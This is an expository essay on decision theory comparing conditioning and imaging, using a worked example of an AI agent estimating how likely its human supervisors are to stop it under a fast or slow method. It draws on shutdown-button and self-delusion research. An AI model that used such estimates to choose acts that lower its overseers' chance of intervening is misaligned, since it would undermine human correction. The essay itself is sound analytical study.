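# Imaging versus conditioning for estimating how an agent's acts change the probability of human intervention

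## The question, and an example to test the answers on

Conditioning and imaging are two rules for estimating how probable one thing is, supposing another. Conditioning uses ordinary conditional probability. Imaging was introduced by the philosopher David Lewis in 1976. An agent that works under human supervision, such as a software agent whose operators can halt it, needs to estimate before it acts how likely people are to stop or correct it under each act open to it. It can use either rule, but the two can give different estimates from the same beliefs.

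Imaging and conditioning can give different answers because "How likely is it that they stop me if I do this?" has two readings. Conditioning answers the first, which is about what else the agent would learn from the news that it was about to do this. Perhaps agents mostly do this sort of thing when something has gone wrong with them, and people mostly stop agents in that condition. Then the act is a bad sign, even if nobody ever reacts to the act itself. Imaging is an attempt to answer the second, which is whether doing this would bring people in when they would otherwise have left the agent alone.

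### Worlds, credence and two kinds of supposition

A *world* is a complete way things might be, though in a worked example it only needs to settle every question the example raises. A proposition such as "people stop the agent" is true in some worlds and false in others. Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true, as Eva, Shear and Fitelson do in *Four Approaches to Supposition* (2022).

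An agent's *credence* in a proposition is its degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Michael Titelbaum, in the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), gives the usual requirements on a rational set of credences. No credence is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their credences. A function P that meets these requirements is a probability function. If there are finitely many worlds, we can give each world a weight so that the weights add up to 1 and the credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

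To suppose a proposition is to treat it as true for the sake of argument. In *indicative* supposition, one reasons as if one had learned that the proposition is true. In *subjunctive* supposition, one reasons as if something had made it true, leaving earlier history unchanged. Fusco gives an everyday example of the difference in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Someone who does not know how rich they are can sensibly think "If I own a Rolex, I am probably rich", since most people who buy a Rolex are rich. They can also sensibly think "If I bought a Rolex, I would be poorer", since the watch is expensive. Their credence in being rich rises on the first supposition and falls on the second.

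*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) gives numbers for a similar case. Alice works in an office where the probability of a fire is 0.005. The alarm goes off in 98% of fires and 15% of the time when there is no fire. If Alice supposes indicatively that the alarm is ringing, her credence in a fire rises to about 0.032. If she supposes it subjunctively, as though the alarm had gone off through a malfunction, that credence stays at 0.005. Her credence that everyone evacuates is 0.98 either way.

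So the two suppositions disagree about what caused the alarm but agree about the evacuation, because the evacuation depends on the alarm alone. If Alice's colleagues could also smell smoke, a fire would make them leave whether or not the alarm rang, and the evacuation would be more probable on the indicative supposition than on the subjunctive one. The suppositions may disagree about human intervention in the same way, even though people stop an agent only after it acts or starts to act, because its supervisors may have evidence of trouble that does not come from the act.

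The important difference between the suppositions is what one holds fixed, and grammar is only a rough guide to which one a speaker has in mind. Gebharter and colleagues mention the remark that if a castle's flag had been flying, the King would have been inside. The remark is subjunctive, but the flag is only a sign of where the King is.

According to Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, indicative supposition is central to testing hypotheses, because evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more probable supposing the hypothesis true than supposing it false. Subjunctive supposition is used for planning, explanation and assigning blame. A supervised agent may well need indicative supposition to work out whether it has a fault and subjunctive supposition to work out what its acts would lead to.

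### Two formulas for the value of an act

Decision theorists usually score an act by its expected utility, which is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Divide the possibilities into states S, exactly one of which obtains (people stop the agent, say, or they do not), and let V(A and S) be the value of doing A when S obtains. There are then two ways to score the act A:

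Evidential expected utility of A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | A) × V(A and S)

Causal expected utility of A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S \ A) × V(A and S)

P(S | A), with an upright bar, is the probability of S on the indicative supposition that the agent does A, and conditioning gives its value. P(S \ A), with a backslash, is the probability of S on the subjunctive supposition that the agent does A, and imaging gives its value. *Evidential decision theory* says that an agent should choose the act with the highest score on the first formula, and *causal decision theory* says that it should choose the act with the highest score on the second.

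The formulas are otherwise the same. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, shows this with one neutral definition, in which an agent revises its probabilities to accommodate the act and then takes the average value of the worlds that remain. Revising by conditioning gives the evidential theory, and revising by imaging gives the causal one. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, likewise holds that evidential and causal theorists share a theory of value but disagree about the epistemic perspective from which to evaluate acts. A supervised agent can therefore attach the same value to being stopped on both theories, and only its estimate of how likely it is to be stopped need change.

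Imaging is one of several ways to obtain the causal score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys the variants, beginning with Robert Stalnaker's 1972 proposal to use the probability of the conditional "if the agent did A, S would obtain". Gibbard and Harper developed that proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). Brian Skyrms and Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about whether and how things depend on what the agent does. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* argues that all of these are theories about what would happen if the agent acted, and shows that they assign the same scores under certain assumptions. One assumption is that there is always a fact about what the chances would be if the agent did A. Where this assumption fails, the choice among versions may matter.

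*Newcomb's problem* is the standard case for telling the evidential and causal theories apart. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing a thousand pounds and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put a million pounds in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

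Suppose your credence that the million is there is 0.95 given that you take one box and 0.05 given that you take two. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses these figures to calculate evidential scores of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. For the causal score, you hold the contents of the box fixed. If your credence that the million is there is q, taking one box scores 1,000,000q and taking both scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both scores higher for every value of q. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right after more than fifty years, though Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, dismissed taking one box as a policy of "managing the news".

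### The running example

Imaging comes from work on conditional sentences and on choice in general. The closest published discussion of people stopping an agent seems to be the literature on shutdown buttons, which contrasts conditional with counterfactual reasoning but does not use imaging by name. The example below is therefore invented, and any results derived from its numbers are calculations, not published findings.

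An agent can do its task by a fast method (A) or a slow one (not-A). The process that produced the agent leaves a build faulty with probability 0.2. Faulty builds strongly tend to pick the fast method, and sound builds strongly tend to avoid it. The people in charge can see some symptoms of a fault, and they stop faulty builds much more often than sound ones. They are also slightly more likely to stop an agent that uses the fast method, whichever build it has. The agent knows the figures in the table, but not which row it is in.

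| Build | Probability of this build | Probability that it picks A | Probability that people stop it under A | Probability that people stop it under not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The build is either faulty or not, the agent either picks A or not, and people either stop it or not, so there are eight possible worlds. Each world's weight is the product of the relevant probabilities in the table. For example, the world in which the build is faulty, the agent picks A and people stop it has weight 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144.

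The build is a *common cause* because it influences both the agent's act and the people's decision to stop it. It resembles the trait that the predictor in Newcomb's problem detects, which influences the choice and, separately, what is in the box. In Newcomb's problem, however, the choice has no effect on what is in the box, whereas the fast method does affect the people in charge. In both rows they are more likely to stop the agent under A than under not-A. The act is therefore evidence about the build and also changes the probability that they intervene, so an estimate that combines the two will not look obviously wrong.

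### Two questions about stopping, and two meanings of "intervention"

The agent can ask two questions about being stopped. It can suppose that it performs an act A and ask whether people will stop it, an event we call I. This is the question considered so far, and its possible answers are P(I | A) and P(I \ A). The agent can also suppose that people stop it and ask what follows, such as whether the task still gets done or how much of value it loses. Designs for shutdown buttons depend mostly on this second question. An agent might answer either question correctly and still get the other badly wrong.

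The difference between news and effects also matters when the agent supposes that people stop it. If it supposes indicatively that they have stopped it, it should think a faulty build more likely than before, and it may have to lower its opinion of the work it has already done. If it supposes subjunctively that they stop it, as though out of the blue, its credence in a fault stays at 0.2 and its opinion of the earlier work doesn't change.

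The word "intervention" can obscure all this because it has two established meanings. *Human intervention*, or I, means that a person stops, overrides or corrects the agent. Writers on causal models also use the word for setting a variable in the model to some value by replacing the mechanism that normally determines it. Gebharter and colleagues use it in this second sense when they equate subjunctive supposition with treating an event as the product of an intervention. The unambiguous name for this operation is a *do-operation*, written do(A) when it sets A.

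A human intervention is not usually a do-operation, because the people who stop the agent have reasons for stopping it. In the running example, those reasons include signs of a fault, so their decision carries information about the agent's build. A do-operation on I would have to cut that link, for instance by using a coin toss to decide whether the agent stops, regardless of its build or method.

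### How much the table leaves open

The table and the general rules for supposing do not settle how likely human intervention is on the supposition that the agent picks A. Joyce states three conditions that any kind of supposition should meet: the result of supposing A is a probability function, it gives A probability 1, and it gives every proposition at least the probability that the proposition and A had together beforehand. Conditioning and imaging both satisfy all three.

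In the running example, these conditions allow the probability of human intervention to range from 0.16 to 0.90. The worlds where the agent picks A and people stop it have a total weight of 0.144 + 0.016 = 0.16, and those where it picks A and people leave it alone have 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.10. The remaining 0.74 lies on worlds where the agent picks the slow method, and anyone who supposes A has to move that weight to worlds where it picks A. Joyce's conditions do not restrict how the weight is distributed among those worlds, and conditioning and imaging are two rules for distributing it. If all of it goes to worlds where people leave the agent alone, the probability of intervention is 0.16. If all of it goes to worlds where they stop the agent, the probability is 0.16 + 0.74 = 0.90.

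## Conditioning: the act as evidence about intervention

Conditioning spreads the 0.74 over the worlds where the agent picks the fast method, in proportion to the weight each of them already has. The usual statement of the rule is the *ratio formula*:

P(I | A) = P(I and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0

Dividing by P(A) multiplies the weight of every world where A is true by the same number, here 1/0.26 or about 3.85. Worlds where A is false drop to 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, describes the same step as a transfer, in which the excluded states hand over all their probability to the remaining ones in proportion to what those already hold. In the running example the transfer looks like this:

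| World | Weight before | Weight given A | Weight given not-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, fast, stopped | 0.144 | 0.554 | 0 |
| Faulty, fast, left alone | 0.036 | 0.138 | 0 |
| Sound, fast, stopped | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Sound, fast, left alone | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0 |
| Faulty, slow, stopped | 0.014 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Faulty, slow, left alone | 0.006 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Sound, slow, stopped | 0.072 | 0 | 0.097 |
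| Sound, slow, left alone | 0.648 | 0 | 0.876 |

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every surviving world by the same factor, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. The first world in the table is nine times as probable as the third, both before and after the agent supposes A. Lewis, in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), took this to be the sense in which conditioning is a minimal change of belief. In the passage that Eva and colleagues quote, he adds that any other way of making A certain would change the relative probabilities of some propositions that imply A.

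The drawback of keeping those ratios is that where conditioning moves the weight does not depend on where the weight came from. Of the 0.74 that must move, 0.72 lies on worlds where the build is sound. Conditioning puts 0.51 of the 0.74 on worlds where the build is faulty, because faulty builds make up most of the worlds where the agent picks the fast method.

### How much of the gap is news about the build

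Adding up the table gives P(I | A) = 0.16/0.26 = 0.615 and P(I | not-A) = 0.086/0.74 = 0.116. The gap is 0.50, although the fast method raises the chance of human intervention by only 0.10, whether the build is faulty or sound.

A formula from Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, shows where the rest comes from. They write the conditional probability of an outcome as a sum over hidden states of the world, with each state weighted by its probability given the act. Here the hidden state is the build:

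P(I | A) = P(I | faulty and A) × P(faulty | A) + P(I | sound and A) × P(sound | A)

The credence that the build is faulty starts at 0.20. It rises to 0.18/0.26 = 0.692 given A and falls to 0.02/0.74 = 0.027 given not-A. The two estimates are therefore:

P(I | A) = 0.8 × 0.692 + 0.2 × 0.308 = 0.615

P(I | not-A) = 0.7 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.973 = 0.116

Moving from not-A to A changes both the rates at which people stop each build and the weights on the builds. The change in rates adds 0.10. The change in weights adds 0.399, because the probability that people stop a build is 0.6 higher if it is faulty, and the credence in a fault differs by 0.665. So about four fifths of the gap comes from the act being evidence about the build. This split doesn't depend on which change is counted first, but only because the fast method adds the same 0.10 for faulty and sound builds. If it raised the stopping rate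 more for faulty builds, the size of each part would depend on the order.

### Where conditioning gives the right answer

The right probability of intervention for someone watching the agent is 0.615. A supervisor who knows the figures and sees an agent of unknown build start on the fast method should be 69% confident that it has a fault and 61.5% confident that somebody will stop it. Out of a thousand agents from this process, about 260 will pick the fast method, and people will stop about 160 of those.

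The supervisor does not need the figures, because counting past cases gives 160 out of 260 directly. The count is right even if nobody knows about faulty builds or why people stop some agents and not others. This is a large practical advantage, since logs of what agents did and what happened next are usually easier to get than knowledge of hidden causes.

The count is accurate only while the same process keeps choosing the acts. If the operators forced all thousand agents to use the fast method, people would stop about 320 of them, not 615. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on world models (systems that learn to predict how a situation will develop after an action), describes the same problem in automated planners. A planner needs to predict what would happen if it took one action instead of another, but its model has learned what followed each action in the logs. The two differ when a hidden cause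 influences both the logged actions and the scene, and the model's prediction error does not reveal the difference. An estimate of 0.615 would likewise pass any test against logs from the original process.

### Acts the agent is certain it will not do

The formula requires P(A) to be above 0, a proviso Titelbaum also attaches to it in Pettigrew and Weisberg's handbook. This restricts its use for an agent that knows itself well. If the agent is certain it will not use the fast method, then P(A) and P(I and A) are both 0, and the formula gives 0/0. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent and its surroundings assigns probability zero to every act except the one the agent will perform.

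*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. If the agent already knows which note it will take, it cannot condition on taking the other, so it cannot use conditioning to check that it has chosen well. A supervised agent could have the same problem. Suppose it decides against the fast method because people would probably stop it. Once it is certain of that decision, it can no longer condition on using the fast method, so it loses the estimate that led to the decision.

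Some philosophers respond by giving up the ratio formula as a definition. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the formula is an inadequate analysis of conditional probability, partly because probability functions can assign zero to things that are possible. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, describes the alternative of taking conditional probability as primitive and treating the formula as at best a truth about it. Fitelson and Hájek (2017), in *Declarations of independence*, recommend a theory of this kind that goes back to Karl Popper. Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the pitfalls of conditioning on zero-probability propositions and concludes that such conditional probabilities are mostly more trouble than they are worth.

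Primitive conditional probabilities would let the supervised agent assign a value to P(I | A) when A has probability zero, but they wouldn't determine that value. If neither build in the running example ever picked the fast method, the agent could keep the table's figures for how often people would stop each build under A. But it would also need a credence that its build is faulty given A, and nothing in the table would fix that credence. P(I | A) could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

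Another remedy is to rule out zero probabilities by assumption. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every available action some probability in every hidden state. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption, called a "grain of uncertainty", and notes that an agent can meet it by giving some probability to the hypothesis that everything happens at random. The ratio is then always defined, but for an act that the agent hardly ever does, the ratio depends on whatever unusual circumstance would lead to the act.

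Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent should conclude that it has been damaged, and it would accept a large loss to be reset. The best action therefore looks bad for a reason unrelated to its effects. A milder version of this problem arises in the running example if sound builds pick the fast method with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1 and every other figure stays the same. P(I | A) then rises from 0.615 to 0.797, although people react to the fast method exactly as they did before.

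Demski and Garrabrant also discuss *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random and learns from what follows. Without something like this, an agent that wrongly expects people to stop it for using the fast method may never use it, and so never find out that it was wrong. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat the results as applying only to exploration.

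How well this works depends on what else leads to the act. If both builds use the fast method only when exploring, and explore equally often, the act is not evidence about the build and P(I | A) is 0.32. In the original example, the builds also pick the fast method when they are not exploring. Suppose each build makes 2% of its choices by flipping a fair coin. P(I | A) calculated from all cases then falls only from 0.615 to 0.604, because few of the fast-method choices are exploratory. To get 0.32, the agent would have to record which choices were random and calculate P(I | A) from those alone.

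Even then, people may respond differently to a random act than to a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an interviewer who can read the source code of an applicant for a security guard job. A theft caused by random exploration may go unpunished as an anomaly, but the interviewer would reject an applicant disposed to steal. Supervisors might similarly overlook a single use of the fast method and still halt an agent whose policy was to use it.

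### Sequence models that treat their own outputs as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items so far, and a language model does this with text. When such a model acts by producing the next item itself, it then conditions on that item in later predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that this can make a model draw false conclusions from its own behaviour, which they called self-delusion.

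Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model has to act without information about where the prize is, it reasonably picks a box at random. It then conditions on its choice. Because the box the expert opened always held the prize in the records, the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, when the correct probability is one half.

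The error comes from one factor in the calculation. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the act and o what the agent then observes. Conditioning on the act gives each possible θ a weight proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ and a)

The middle factor is the evidence that the act provides about the hidden fact θ. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the act, because the expert knew θ. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should drop this factor when the model itself chose the act without knowing θ, which amounts to treating the act as a do-operation.

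They also simulated a gambling task with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When the model conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs. In one of them it pulled the same wrong lever in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five rounds paid out. When it treated its choices as do-operations, it ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three runs.

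Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it. When the model pulls a lever, its odds that this lever is the best, rather than some other given lever, rise by a factor of 6 (0.6/0.1). If the lever then fails to pay out, those odds fall by a factor of only 3 (0.75/0.25). The model therefore becomes more confident in a lever each time it pulls it and loses.

The same thing can happen with faults and human intervention. Suppose a model is trained on logs from both builds in the running example and runs on a machine that may itself be faulty, but the fault has no influence on what the model picks. At first it picks the fast method with probability 0.26. If it does so and conditions on the choice, its credence in a fault rises to 0.69 and its credence that people will stop it rises to 0.615. If it has to choose a method again, and choices in the logs depended only on the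 build, its random first choice will lead it to imitate a faulty build and pick the fast method with probability 0.65.

In the original example, by contrast, the build does influence the choice. The act is therefore good evidence of a fault, for the agent as much as for an observer, and concluding that a fault is likely is not a delusion. The result of Ortega and colleagues applies to models whose acts come from a different process than the one that generated their data. It does not show that an agent should never learn from its own acts.

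Ortega and colleagues expected the fault to matter little when other observations reveal the hidden fact, and a lot when they are ambiguous. They propose letting the model act during training and then correcting it with what the expert would have done. This requires an available expert who knows the hidden fact, because recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general. Imitation learning researchers still study the problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats it as a case of hidden common causes, and also gives the example of a driving system that sees its brake light in the camera image and learns to brake whenever the light is on.

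Experiments on language models since 2025 have found effects that look much like self-delusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models showed the effect too, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a more persistent effect on harder problems. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and led to new errors of similar structure. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), mistakes in a model's earlier turns can mislead it even on problems where it was initially confident.

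A model in these experiments might be inferring that a poor problem-solver wrote the transcript, which would be self-delusion in the strict sense, or it might be copying a pattern. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) comes closer to isolating the inference. Armstrong fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the effect on its answer to a different question about chess. The first answer carried no information about chess or the model's views, because Armstrong chose it, but it still shifted later answers in 22 open-weight models. Some of this may be faithful role-play, because in the main set-up the model was told to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey, and a real person's answers are correlated. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect, so it may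 be possible to keep a model's output in the context without the model treating it as evidence. None of these experiments measured a model's estimate of how likely people were to stop it.

Other researchers deliberately build agents that condition on their own acts. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that update their beliefs about the world on what they do as well as on what they observe. An agent facing a copy of itself can then take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also choose conditioning because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and "do not easily allow for causal intervention". A supervised agent built on such a model would therefore tend to estimate 0.615, whichever question its designers meant it to answer.

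Whether such agents learn reliably is partly an open question. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They prove that some sequences of actions would keep it from learning even an environment that only repeats each action back. Rescaling its predictions to always add up to 1 fixes this for deterministic environments. The proof of failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself.

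## Imaging when each world has one nearest alternative

Conditioning requires only a probability function. Imaging also requires specifying, for each world where the agent does not do A, which world there would have been if it had. Stalnaker introduced a way to do this in his 1968 theory of conditional sentences. His *selection function* takes a world w and a proposition A that is true in at least one world, and returns the nearest world to w where A is true, written σ(A, w). The nearest world is the one most similar to w, which you get by changing w as little as possible to make A true.

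Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, list the conditions that such a function may meet. With finitely many worlds, Stalnaker's version comes down to four:

- A is true in the selected world.
- If A is already true in w, the selected world is w itself.
- There is exactly one selected world.
- If B is true in the nearest A-world to w, and A is true in the nearest B-world to w, those two worlds are the same.

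The last condition keeps the selections consistent with a single ranking of worlds by nearness to w. The third condition is a strong assumption, since two worlds might be equally near to w, but Lewis's original rule depends on it.

Under that rule, each world where A is false gives its whole probability to its nearest A-world. *About Updating* (2013) puts this in a compact formula, which in the present notation is:

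P(w \ A) = the sum of P(v) over all worlds v for which σ(A, v) = w

An A-world is its own nearest A-world, so it keeps its probability and may gain more from worlds where A is false. A world where A is false is never selected, so its probability drops to 0. The total stays at 1 because each world's probability goes to exactly one A-world. P(I \ A) is the sum of P(w \ A) over the worlds where people stop the agent.

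Lewis's example has three equally probable worlds. A is true in the first two, and the second is the nearest A-world to the third. To apply this to an agent, let A mean that the agent uses the fast method. Suppose that in the third world it uses the slow method and people stop it, as they would have whatever it did.

| World | Probability before | Conditioned on A | Imaged on A |
|---|---|---|---|
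| Fast, left alone | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Fast, stopped | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Slow, stopped | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning splits the third world's probability equally between the other two, so P(I | A) is 1/2. Imaging moves all of it to the second world, so P(I \ A) is 2/3. If people in the third world had stopped the agent because it was slow, the nearest A-world would have been the first, and P(I \ A) would have been 1/3, but P(I | A) would still have been 1/2.

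### The running example

The eight worlds of the running example are too coarse for this rule. In one of them, the build is sound and people leave the agent alone while it uses the slow method. In some versions of that world, people would have stopped the agent if it had used the fast method, and in others they would not have, so the world has no single nearest A-world until we specify which version it is.

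We can fix this by sorting worlds according to how people would respond to each method. People stop 70% of faulty builds that use the slow method. Suppose they would have stopped all of these under the fast method too. The stopping rate for faulty builds under the fast method is 80%, so a further 10% are builds that people would stop only if they used it, and people would leave the remaining 20% alone either way. For sound builds the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. Multiplying by the probability of each build gives:

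| What people would do | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent under either method | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Stop it only under the fast method | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Leave it alone under either method | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The nearest alternative to any world is the one with the same build and the same row of the table, but the other method. Imaging on A moves every world to its fast version, where people stop the agent in the first two rows, so P(I \ A) = 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32. Imaging on not-A moves every world to its slow version, where people stop the agent only in the first row, so P(I \ not-A) = 0.22. The gap is 0.10, compared with 0.50 under conditioning, and it equals the weight of the worlds where the choice of method decides whether people intervene. If the operators forced a thousand agents to use the fast method, people would stop 320 of them, which matches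 the imaging result of 0.32.

This sorting assumes that the fast method never prevents an intervention. But some people might stop a slow agent and leave a fast one alone, for instance because a slow run takes up a machine they need. The stopping rates in the example allow such worlds a total weight of up to 0.12. At that maximum, the middle row of the table would rise from 0.10 to 0.22, and the method would matter in 34% of cases. P(I \ A) and P(I \ not-A) would not change, but the gap of 0.10 between them would be the difference between 0.22 and 0.12.

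The estimates themselves rest on a different assumption, which is that if two agents of the same build used the same method, people would treat them alike, whichever method each actually picked. The 20% stopping rate for sound builds under the fast method comes from the tenth of sound builds that pick that method, and the calculation applies the same rate to the other nine tenths. If we knew only that the fast method never prevents an intervention, P(I \ A) could be anything from 0.246 to 0.90. Imaging narrows this range only because of what we have assumed about the causes of human intervention.

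Given those assumptions, imaging works even for acts that the agent is certain it will not do. *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) points out that imaging on A is meaningful even when P(A) is 0. If neither build ever picked the fast method, all the probability would lie on slow worlds, and moving each world's probability to its fast version would still give 0.32. The estimate also stays at 0.32 if sound builds pick the fast method only one time in a thousand, whereas P(I | A) rises to 0.797. An agent that rejects the fast method because people would probably stop it can therefore keep the estimate that led it to reject the method. But it needs information about how people would respond to the fast method, which a log of slow runs doesn't contain.

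### The probability of a conditional

Lewis developed imaging to find out what the probability of a conditional is. Write A > C for "if A were so, C would be so". On Stalnaker's theory, A > C is true in a world w if C is true in σ(A, w). In *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities*, Lewis proved that the probability of this conditional is the imaged probability of C:

P(A > C) = P(C \ A), whenever A is true in at least one world

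The proof takes five steps.

1. The probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. So P(A > C) is the sum of P(w) over the worlds w where A > C is true.
2. By Stalnaker's definition, these are the worlds w for which C is true in σ(A, w).
3. Sort them into groups according to their nearest A-world. Each world belongs to exactly one group, because it has exactly one nearest A-world.
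4. Take a world v where C is true. The total weight of the worlds whose nearest A-world is v is P(v \ A), by the definition of imaging.
5. Adding up P(v \ A) over all the worlds v where C is true gives P(C \ A).

In the running example, "if the agent used the fast method, people would stop it" is true in the first two rows of the table, which have a total weight of 0.32. The agent's estimate is thus its credence in an ordinary proposition, which is either true or false in each world.

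Step 3 assumes a single nearest world, and Flaminio and colleagues prove that the theorem requires this assumption. If a world has several nearest A-worlds, they count the conditional as true only if C is true in all of them. An imaging rule that divides the world's probability among them adds part of it to the probability of C even if C is true in only some, so P(A > C) can be lower than the imaged probability of C.

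Lewis also proved a converse. If the probability of a conditional always equals the probability of C after some reasonable revision that makes A certain, then the conditional is one of Stalnaker's. This is because an agent that is certain of every detail of the world gives every proposition, including the conditional, a probability of 0 or 1. The revised probability of C must then also be 0 or 1 for every C, so the revision must move all the agent's credence to a single world.

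Stalnaker conjectured that P(A > C) equals P(C | A). Lewis's *triviality results* show that no conditional with a fixed meaning can satisfy this equation in general. If one did, the equation would have to hold both after the agent learned C, when P(C | A) is 1, and after it learned not-C, when P(C | A) is 0. Weighting these two cases by P(C) and P(not-C) gives the conditional a probability of P(C). So P(C | A) would always equal P(C), and no proposition could be evidence for any other. But a fair die lands on six with probability 1/6, and with probability 1/3 given that it lands on an even number. In the running example, P(I | A) is 0.615, but it would have to equal P(I), which is 0.246.

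Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, showed that the equation still fails if an agent can learn only the members of some finite set of mutually exclusive evidence propositions. It also fails if evidence never makes the agent completely certain. Lewis acknowledged that his arguments do not affect conditionals whose meaning varies with the beliefs of the person using them. Fusco and Mandelkern (2024), in *Day 4*, explain that defenders of the view that conditionals vary in this way deny that the conditional means the same after the agent learns C as it did before. Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, uses models built on selection functions to show that a version of Stalnaker's equation for such conditionals is consistent.

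Lewis once entertained the identity he later refuted. *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* (Schwarz, 2026) discusses a passage from Lewis's abandoned textbook on confirmation theory. In that passage, Lewis treats "C if A" as true whenever A is false or C is true, but also as presupposing A. He then defines a measure that conditions on whatever a sentence presupposes before evaluating it. In the running example, "people stop the agent if it uses the fast method" is true in every slow world, so its probability would be 0.90 without the presupposition. Conditioning on the presupposition leaves only the fast worlds, so the measure gives 0.16/0.26 = 0.615.

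Schwarz quotes Daniel Nolan's review of the manuscripts. Nolan thinks the proposal fails for the same reasons as other attempts to equate the two. Schwarz disagrees, because the triviality proofs rely on laws of probability that Lewis's measure does not obey. Schwarz seems to be right about the proofs, but if the measure does not obey those laws, it is misleading to call it a probability. Schwarz suspects that this was one of Lewis's reasons for dropping the idea.

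Ordinary conditionals may express either estimate. Fusco and Mandelkern describe a proposal by Stefan Kaufmann that "if" sentences have a global and a local reading. In the running example, the global reading weights the two stopping rates by the probability of each build given A, which gives 0.615. The local reading weights them by the original probabilities of the builds, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Fusco and Mandelkern identify the local reading with imaging. An operator who asks an agent "If you use the fast method, will we stop you?" could therefore get either number, even if the agent understands the question.

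### Two senses of minimal change

Conditioning changes an agent's beliefs minimally in the sense that it keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the A-worlds the same. Lewis thought imaging had an equal claim to be minimal, because it involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds".

In the running example, these two aims conflict. Conditioning moves most of the slow worlds' weight to faulty builds, although nearly all of it comes from sound ones. Imaging leaves each build's total weight unchanged but distorts the ratios between worlds' probabilities. Before imaging, the world where people stop a faulty build that uses the fast method is nine times as probable as the world where they stop a sound build that uses it. After imaging, each has a probability of 0.16.

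The appropriate sense of "minimal" depends on whether the agent is learning about the world or considering a change to it. Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* illustrates this with a fruit basket that you think is equally likely to contain an apple and a banana, just a pear, or just an apple. You then hear that there is no banana in the basket. If a reliable observer is describing the contents, you should rule out the first possibility, and your credence that there is an apple falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If you hear it from someone who loves bananas and would have eaten any that was there, the first possibility turns into the third, because eating the banana leaves the apple in place, and your credence in an apple stays at 2/3. Conditioning gives 1/2, and imaging gives 2/3.

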